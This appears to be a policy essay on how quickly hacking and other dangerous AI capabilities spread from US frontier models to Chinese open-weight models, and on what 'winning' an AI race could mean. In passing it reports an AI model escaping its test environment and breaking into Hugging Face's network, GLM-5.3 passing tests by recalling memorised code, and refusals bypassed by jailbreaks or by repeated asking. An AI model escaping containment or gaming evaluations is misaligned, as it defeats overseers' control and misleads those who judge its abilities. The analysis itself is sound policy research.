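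Broader tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), but GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws that testers had planted in public software. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code, as the company has also seen closed models do. Such memory would help much less with a flaw that nobody has found yet, so the score probably overstates the model's skill at finding new ones.

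Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those are the models of January or February 2026, before the April jump. GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview in one specialised skill, but not in hacking as a whole.

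A later result suggests that the gap may be shrinking. In November, the evaluation company Vals found that a DeepSeek model performed only slightly worse than Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). This is one company's test, and others have not yet found the same result.

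Moonshot instead tried to limit hacking ability in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises, and said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The model is otherwise very strong. By the company's own figures in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of realistic programming work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4.

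If the curbs work, a developer can publish a model that is near the frontier in programming but not in hacking, and general progress would not automatically spread hacking ability. The curbs may not work, because programming and hacking draw on many of the same skills, and because anyone who has the weights can train the model on the missing material. That would take more expertise than downloading a model, so the curbs might still stop less capable attackers.

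### Why the estimates of the lag differ

CAISI's best-known estimate of the lag is longer than the British one. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier overall.

CAISI calculated it with a method from educational testing, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

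*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so the estimated lag is about eight months.

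The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100. It scored 32 per cent on hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71, and 44 per cent on a software test that CAISI keeps private, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the different tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model looks only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results. Private tests also make the figure more credible, because their answers can't have been in a model's training data.

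The measured gap also depends on which model is tested. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about two months after CAISI tested V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking alone, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The British result on the short tasks was also a four-month gap, although the two agencies used different tests.

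The lag is even shorter on Epoch AI's general index, where open models trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available at each date | General capability | 4 on average |
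| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 |

Since 2025, the lag in months between Chinese and US models seems to have shrunk in hacking, but general capability shows no such trend. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. It solved 40 per cent of a standard set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5, already three months old, solved 73.5 per cent. It also did worse than Claude Opus 4, which was about half a year old. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came closer to the US models of their time. On general capability, Edwards and Emberson found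 a slightly longer lag than the three months Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. Most of these differences are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them.

The gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same, because a follower that is always five months behind falls further short whenever the leader speeds up. Something like this happened in 2026, when K3 was better than any earlier open model but scored less than half as high as the leading closed models on ExploitBench. A supporter of the race who cites a widening gap in ability and a critic who cites a short and perhaps shrinking lag can therefore both be right.

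These figures also show the lag at its shortest, because the British institute and CAISI compare each open model with closed models on the day the open one comes out. The gap then grows until the next open release. A more useful measure for defenders is the time between a particular ability first appearing at the frontier and first appearing in a model that anyone can download. For Mythos Preview's exploit-writing, that was the four and a half months mentioned above.

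### Who can use these models to attack

The agencies switched off some of the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but customers can't do that. A criminal therefore has to compare what an open model can do with what a closed model will do with its safeguards on. If Fasano and colleagues are right that simple tricks work on GLM-5.3 and fail on Claude, then GLM-5.3 may be more useful to an attacker, regardless of how the two models score on benchmarks.

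Open models have some safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added a public "jailbreak", text meant to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. In the British study, V4 Pro sometimes declined tasks, but the researchers got past this by asking again a few times. A user who runs the weights privately can also remove the refusals.

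Attackers still need to rent or buy chips to run the large models, but this doesn't take much money at the prices the agencies report. Some may not pay at all. Japan's institute mentions reports that intruders have installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers, leaving the victims to pay for the hardware.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. Misuse is even harder to track, because an attacker can run the weights in private.

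### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology, and it concerns refusals more than abilities. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to several models. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in greater detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so they were not an easy way to get more information from it.

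The test recorded whether a model complied and how detailed its reply was, but not whether the reply was correct, so a model that confidently describes a procedure that doesn't work would get a high score. The result also has little bearing on determined users, because anyone who has removed a model's refusals can get any information it is able to provide. For those users, the difference between GLM-5.2 and a stricter open model might disappear.

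GLM-5.2 probably contains considerable scientific knowledge. It scored 91.4 per cent on graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and a few points below GPT-5.5. On a harder science test it scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 83 for Mythos Preview. The gaps are far larger in hacking, where GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57. General scientific knowledge has therefore spread almost completely to open models. However, none of the science questions is about weapons, and much of the knowledge was in textbooks long before any model was trained on it.

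To make a biological weapon, a person would have to obtain materials, carry out delicate laboratory work, notice when it had gone wrong, and then produce and release enough of the agent to do harm, all without being caught. A model might help with some of these steps, particularly by explaining why an experiment failed, but it can't supply the materials or the hands-on practice. To measure how much difference a model makes, researchers have to give some beginners access to it and others only ordinary sources, then compare what the two groups achieve in a real laboratory. Even a high score on a question-and-answer test is no substitute for this comparison.

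The gap between getting an answer from a model and acting on it is much smaller in hacking than in biology. When GLM-5.3 writes a working exploit in a test, it has produced the tool an attacker would use, and Japan's institute stressed that it had run the code to confirm that it worked. The attacker still has to get the exploit past a real system's defences, but does not need a laboratory. So we can learn rather little about biology from evidence that hacking capabilities have spread.

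### Attacks in the real world

Reports of hijacked cloud computers suggest that some attackers use open-weight models. It is less clear whether those models have led to serious attacks. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence that no such attacks took place. Investigators can usually see what intruders did but not which model they used, and serious intrusions can go unnoticed for months.

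Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three incidents in which AI did much more than help with routine work. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI had done almost all of the work. In July 2026 an AI model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

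Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, uses these cases to argue that the United States must build "cyber overmatch". The cases show that AI can carry out serious intrusions outside a test, but they are weaker evidence that this capability has spread. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still held by OpenAI, its developer, and the suspected attackers in the August case had a state's resources, if the suspicion is correct. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence, so the spread of these models also helps defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics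 within a week, faster than a hospital can.

### A verdict for each domain

The premise that dangerous capabilities have already spread is largely true of hacking, except for the newest abilities. Anyone with a modest budget can now run a model that breaks into small, weakly defended networks in tests and writes some working exploits. The best closed models remain well ahead, but so far each new ability has stayed exclusive to them for only months. Restraint by a single developer, such as Moonshot, has not changed this, because Z.ai had already published a more dangerous model.

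In biology, the premise that dangerous capabilities have already spread is unproven. Open models have most of the scientific knowledge of closed ones and refuse fewer sensitive questions. But building a weapon also takes skills and materials that can't be downloaded, and the results on GLM-5.2 don't measure how much a model helps with those. For biology to support the argument, there would have to be evidence that a person with an open model gets further in the laboratory than a similar person without one.

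Little public evidence exists on misuse. Some attackers apparently run open-weight models, but by early October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The worst autonomous intrusions on record don't yet show that small groups can do what previously only leading laboratories and states could do.

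## What "winning" could mean, and which meanings the spread rules out

Even if a hacking ability stays exclusive for only a few months, whether anyone can win the race depends on what the winner is supposed to get. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn describes better AI as only the first step. The AI must give its owner a specific advantage over a competitor, and the owner then needs a plan for turning that advantage into profit or military victory while the competitor tries to stop it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Dario Amodei, who had warned of the dangers of a Chinese lead, which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

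Officials and analysts have given at least five answers, which differ in what the winner must hold alone.

| Meaning of winning | What the winner must hold alone | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing a finish line first | Only the fact of having arrived first | No set time |
| Gaining a decisive strategic advantage | The power to overrule every rival | Until it can stop rivals from catching up |
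| Keeping a lasting lead | First place, but not any particular ability | Indefinitely |
| Leading in markets and standards | Most of the world's users | As long as the users stay |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile hands | Each dangerous ability | Until defences are ready |

### Crossing a finish line first

The White House's comparison of AI with the space race implies a finish line. Arbel and Tokson object that military AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, because each side keeps adding capabilities and last year's leader has to compete again this year. In their view, a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival. It could do this by conquering the rival, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it afterwards, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to force submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean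 any of this by "winning", they should say so publicly.

The list omits the possibility that a rival drops out. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without an American invasion, and many Americans remember that as winning the Cold War. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons and later became a rival again. A competition can evidently stop without conquest, but it may later resume.

The usual finish line proposed for the AI race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is coming and asks what the first country to build it would gain. The gains would not be automatic, because the country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might fail.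 AGI might also arrive so gradually that nobody could say who had built it first. CNAS wants the United States to compete hard, but it also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, which makes sense only if the runner-up can still catch up.

Spread can't change which country was first, but it can make being first much less valuable. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that being first to the atomic bomb clearly mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it before the United States. He is much less sure that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted only four years. The two cases differ because in 1945 the United States was already at war and used the bomb within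 weeks of testing it. Being first is most valuable to a country that will use its weapon before anyone else has one, and few American officials say they plan to do that with AI.

### Gaining a decisive strategic advantage

Some supporters of the race do have something close to this in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a technological lead big enough to bring "complete world domination". Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that any country will get such an advantage. Wang points out that Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely, so unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States will lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

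Wang's condition matters because even a lead of a few months can be large if a lot happens in that time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a country whose AI could do AI research by itself might leap far ahead from a lead of that size. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks and spying would still move at human speed, so they might not help the followers much. We can't settle this from the lags measured so far, because no country had made such a leap in the period they cover.

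The political scientist James Fearon raises a different objection, which would hold even if the technology never spread. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

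To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, and the rival could cheaply add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, Fearon notes, and a desperate government could try the same with small nuclear devices.

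His argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. He accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a country without them, or marginal territory from a nuclear power that cares too little about it to risk escalation. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders at will, though he considers that fanciful.

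Trying to gain such an advantage could be dangerous even if nobody can succeed. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, right or wrong. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation.

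The spread of dangerous capabilities therefore makes a decisive advantage less likely, but does not rule one out if AI progress becomes extremely fast. China's nuclear weapons are probably a bigger obstacle to a decisive US advantage.

### Keeping a lasting lead

Spread does not rule out a lasting lead, because the falling cost of training helps the leader as well as its followers. But leading in everything may be hard. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, forecast in January 2026 that neither country would win outright (*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), reposted by QOSHE from Foreign Affairs). In his view the competition is splitting into separate contests over the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one does not automatically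 carry over to the others. American firms make the best models and control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with about 10 per cent for Chinese firms. Chinese companies might sell slightly worse but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines. Kahl calls the likely result "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each superpower leads in different areas.

He thought President Trump had made this outcome more likely in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. The effect seems to have been small at first. The Chinese government required companies to get its approval before buying the chips, and remarks some months later by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had sold none. But Kahl's forecast doesn't depend on the H200. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China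 AI Race*, China already accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent many years working in China, separates the competition by its rules instead of its fields. He distinguishes four kinds:

- In a *simple race*, competitors try to reach a benchmark first, and there is one winner.
- In an *arms race*, each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny technology to the other.
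- In an *innovation race*, competitors play many rounds, and many of them can win, for instance in robotics.
- In a *platform race*, the game never ends, and success depends on how many developers and customers build on a company's products.

Graylin thinks the United States has put most of its effort into the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in the other two, which he believes create more lasting value. He argues that a lead in the simple race is worth little because the top position on benchmarks changes every month.

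This last argument confuses companies with countries. First place can pass from Anthropic to OpenAI to Google without leaving the United States. Graylin's example from hacking has the same problem. He takes the fact that GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview as evidence that such advantages are very brief, but both models are American and closed. He also puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, while the British and American governments measured four to eight months on most of their tests. The American lead over China has often been narrow, but it has so far lasted for years.

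In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races. They want the United States to win four of them: the races to reach AGI, to use AI in national security, to use it throughout the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They fear that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider contest. Compute might help the leader stay ahead. In simulations by the research organisation RAND, described in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a leader sometimes pulls steadily further ahead by reinvesting its income in chips, even though the technology spreads fairly freely.

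### Leading in markets and standards

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, gave perhaps the clearest definition of winning by any official. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying that America wins if 80 per cent of the world uses the American "tech stack", meaning its chips, data centres and models, and loses if 80 per cent uses China's. To win in this sense, a country has to attract customers, and keeping a capability secret can make that harder.

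Releasing open-weight models has helped Chinese companies reach many users. Graylin reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 variants of them. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends that the United States release open models too and treat the contest as a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that uses AI most widely does best.

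It is less clear how much power this kind of victory brings. Cursor, an American company, presented a coding model as its own, but it turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot gained a reputation from this but little power over Cursor, because it had published the weights. A supplier of chips or closed models has much more control. Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. This argument is more plausible for closed models than for open ones, because users of open models can change the rules.

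Arbel and Tokson doubt that market leadership will last. A telephone network becomes more useful to each customer as others join, which protects the company that grew first. AI models have few such effects, and users can switch when a rival offers a better price. They concede that companies may still find ways to keep their customers. Even if companies don't, a country can lead the market for a long time, but its companies will have to keep earning that lead.

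### Keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile hands

Many people hope that winning will also keep them safe. Sorting dangerous capabilities by what makes them dangerous helps to judge that hope. The terms below are not standard.

A *threshold capability* is dangerous once it reaches a fixed level, however capable others are. A model that can break into a hospital running old software endangers that hospital, even if a laboratory in California has a model that could break into a bank. A *contest capability* is valuable only if it is better than the opponent's. A fighter pilot's software has to beat the enemy's current software, so software that only matches last year's best may be worth nothing.

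Some abilities can be either kind, depending on the target. Writing exploits is a threshold capability against a water utility that rarely updates its systems, but closer to a contest capability against a military network whose defenders use the newest models to find and repair flaws every day. Nuclear deterrence also works by a threshold. North Korea needs only enough warheads that some would probably get through, not as many as the United States has.

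Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading country's best model reaches a dangerous level in month 0 and open-weight models reach it in month 6. Defenders start work in month 0 and need 12 months to repair the systems that the new ability threatens. From month 6 to month 12, anyone with the hardware can attack systems that have not yet been repaired, including those in the leading country. This period does not get shorter even if the leader always stays six months ahead of the open models.

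In general, if the lag is *L* months and defenders need *D* months from the time the ability first appears, people are exposed for

*E* = max(0, *D* − *L*) months.

With *D* = 12 and *L* = 6, defenders are exposed for six months. If the lag falls to four months, exposure rises to eight. If the lag stays at six months but defenders cut their work to six, exposure disappears, although the ability spreads just as fast as before. If the work still takes 12 months and they start only when the open model appears, they are exposed for all 12.

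The danger can also become permanent. Suppose the frontier reaches a new dangerous level every six months and each level again takes 12 months to defend against. Exposure to the first level runs from month 6 to month 12, exposure to the second from month 12 to month 18, and so on. From month 6 onward, the defenders are always exposed to some level, even though they eventually defend against each one.

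The same six-month lead has a different value for a contest capability, because the leader's air force always fights with better software than an opponent six months behind, provided it adopts new models quickly enough. Graylin doubts that it does. American military certification can take over a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. A six-month lead in frontier models disappears if the armed forces take a year longer than their opponents to adopt them.

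The example is simplified. Attackers don't all get an ability on the same day, because a rich criminal group can run a large open model before a poor group can, and defenders don't all finish on the same day either. A policy that can't keep an ability from everyone may still keep it from many people for a while, and each month of delay reduces *E* if defenders use the time. Spread therefore rules out permanently keeping dangerous hacking abilities from attackers, but not delaying their access. Biological weapons could turn out differently, because the ability to build one has not clearly spread.

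### Are rogue groups the greater danger?

Graylin and Triolo argued in January 2025 that rogue groups are a greater danger than rival states, because governments can deter each other. If so, much of the case for racing China addresses the smaller problem. Graylin repeated the claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Nuclear powers have aimed weapons at each other for decades without firing them, he says, because they know how escalation would end, but terrorists don't care about retaliation and may even welcome it. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) similarly argues that powerful nations can deter one another, so it concentrates on keeping large amounts of compute from terrorists and rogue states.

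Deterrence works only if the victim knows whom to punish. Everyone would see where a missile came from, but a government could carry out a cyberattack or sabotage in secret, as Kreps and colleagues point out. An attacker might also disguise an operation as another country's work. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, therefore proposes an emergency line between Washington and Beijing so each could clarify the source of an attack. Graylin wants such hotlines too, so that neither government mistakes a terrorist attack for one by the other. But the same confusion would let a state pass off its own attack as the work of terrorists, which weakens the deterrence Graylin relies on.

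The spread of threshold capabilities makes attacks harder to attribute. When only two or three governments can carry out a certain attack, the victim has a short list of suspects. Once anyone can download a model capable of it, each of those governments can plausibly blame somebody else. Spread to small groups may therefore also make states more willing to attack.

States and groups are also hard to separate. Fearon worries about terrorism by groups "ambiguously connected with states", and a government can supply such a group with tools and deny involvement. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the dialogue that produced Chan's essay, stresses that models, data and skilled people move through networks that include companies and individual developers as well as governments. Groups also vary in what they want. When Graylin described attackers who welcome retaliation, his interviewer, James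 Lindsay, objected that cybercriminals want cash, and Graylin accepted the distinction. A gang that lives on ransoms has reasons to avoid arrest and to keep its victims able to pay, so governments can probably deter it to some degree.

Graylin's argument is more convincing on biological weapons. States have mostly refrained from using them, and Fearon suggests this is because they fear retaliation and can't easily keep their own people from getting sick. A group that wanted mass death would have neither reason to hold back. Fearon says that if AI let anyone design, build and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. The argument depends on AI giving people the practical ability to do so.

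There are some harms, however, that only a state can inflict. No terrorist group can invade Taiwan or start a full-scale nuclear war by launching its own missiles. A government can also use AI to watch and censor its own citizens, and foreign threats of retaliation are unlikely to prevent that. Kahl and Mitre fear that China will export such systems along with its technology. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project takes power with the help of AI loyal to one person. All of these could happen even if no terrorist ever obtained a dangerous model.

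Graylin calls misuse by hackers and terrorists a certainty, which is fair, since criminals already use AI. But a certain danger is not necessarily a greater one. A 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people has the same expected death toll as a certainty of attacks that kill one million. Nobody has reliable figures for either danger. Rogue groups are probably the more frequent danger, and one that a lead over China does little to prevent, but Graylin and Triolo have not shown that they are the greater danger.

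### How much of "cannot be won" survives

Critics who say the race cannot be won are right if winning means permanent safety from hacking, which no lead can provide. They are probably also right if it means world domination, though mainly for reasons other than the spread of capabilities. But spread does not stop a country from leading in models or chips for many years, and releasing models openly can even help it win the market.

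The broad claim can also mislead people about the consequences of losing. A country that stopped competing in a contest capability might soon face an opponent with better weapons. Fearon's argument suggests that China could not conquer the United States this way, but it is much less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the race tend to make the opposite mistake of treating victory in one sense as victory in every sense. When Trump argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks of AI, he treated having the best models as if it meant being safe from everyone else's. In the illustrative example, the leader has the best models every month but is still exposed to other people's for half a year. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, avoid this mistake by giving up winning as a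 goal. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster whoever reaches AGI first. They would neither race to AGI nor try to slow it down.

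## What a national lead can still buy

A country can gain a lot from being ahead even if it never wins in any final sense. Most serious supporters of the race accept that models spread, but they argue that the leader gets benefits that a copied model doesn't bring, or gets benefits early enough to matter.

### Running millions of copies

What someone can do with a downloaded model depends on the chips they have. One copy of Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so holding it takes at least 18 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent that many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's total. That puts the total at about two million, enough to hold around 110,000 copies if the chips did nothing else. Each copy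 could serve many users at once.

The United States could hold about seven times as much AI compute as China. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips that China made itself. Kahl's figures from January, which QOSHE reposted, were almost the same, although he counted the compute that each country's firms control, wherever it is located. The two measures could diverge, since American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent chips there.

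China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms are also short of money, earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

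The best reply is that a rival doesn't need to match America's total computing power to build a frontier model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 29,000 H100s, or about 1.5 per cent of China's estimated stock, would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

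The leading laboratories also have less compute to work with than national totals suggest. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that they were not using a large part of the world's AI compute. An attacker needs only one copy of a model to break into a hospital, regardless of how many copies the Pentagon can run.

A lead in compute gives little protection and doesn't keep rivals from the frontier. It is valuable when a country wants to use AI on a large scale, such as throughout its economy or to search millions of programs for flaws. It also helps with AI research, because a laboratory tests many ideas for each one it uses in a finished model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for that research.

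### When a short lead could grow

If AI systems can do AI research, a better model helps to build the next one, and a lead of a few months might grow much larger. Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*. Whether it speeds up or peters out depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, at a speed proportional to the efficiency of their algorithms, *A*. Suppose also that *A* = *R*ʳ, where *R* is the total research done so far, so efficiency doubles *r* times whenever total research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore come faster over time if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1, even though AI is doing all the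 research.

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that a follower makes the same progress six months later without copying anything.

| *r* | Months taken by the first three doublings | Leader's efficiency compared with the follower's after 6 months | The same after 15 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
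| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 2 times | 4.4 times |

The follower stays six months behind in every row. A government that tracked only the lag in months could not tell whether the leader's advantage was shrinking, holding steady or growing very rapidly.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will produce a lasting lead. They write that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that extra compute has so far brought steadily smaller gains, so a competitor would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. But progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns. Even when *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 41 per cent more research than the last, but the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling comes sooner.

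Their second objection is that hardware and electricity will eventually set the limit, and that China may do better there. They wrongly write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. It added about 430 gigawatts, around a third of American capacity but still several times what the United States added that year. For now chips hold China back more than power does, so its electricity would help mainly if it could get more chips.

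The need for experiments is a more immediate constraint. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, ten times the labour with no extra compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress. In the simple model above, it raises the value of *r* needed for acceleration from 1 to about 1.8, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

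That makes self-improvement less likely to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, but it makes owning more chips more valuable. Once AI supplies the labour, that labour also needs chips, so under the formula a country with seven times the compute could progress up to seven times as fast. The real advantage would be smaller, because several American companies split that compute and repeat one another's experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on two possible outcomes of the US-China competition, relies on this link between compute and progress. It argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation.

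### What the evidence of 2026 adds

When Arbel and Tokson published their essay in May, the argument about self-improvement was largely theoretical. Since then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and that, tentatively, about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI help. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

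The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other laboratories' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much real work. METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible reading.

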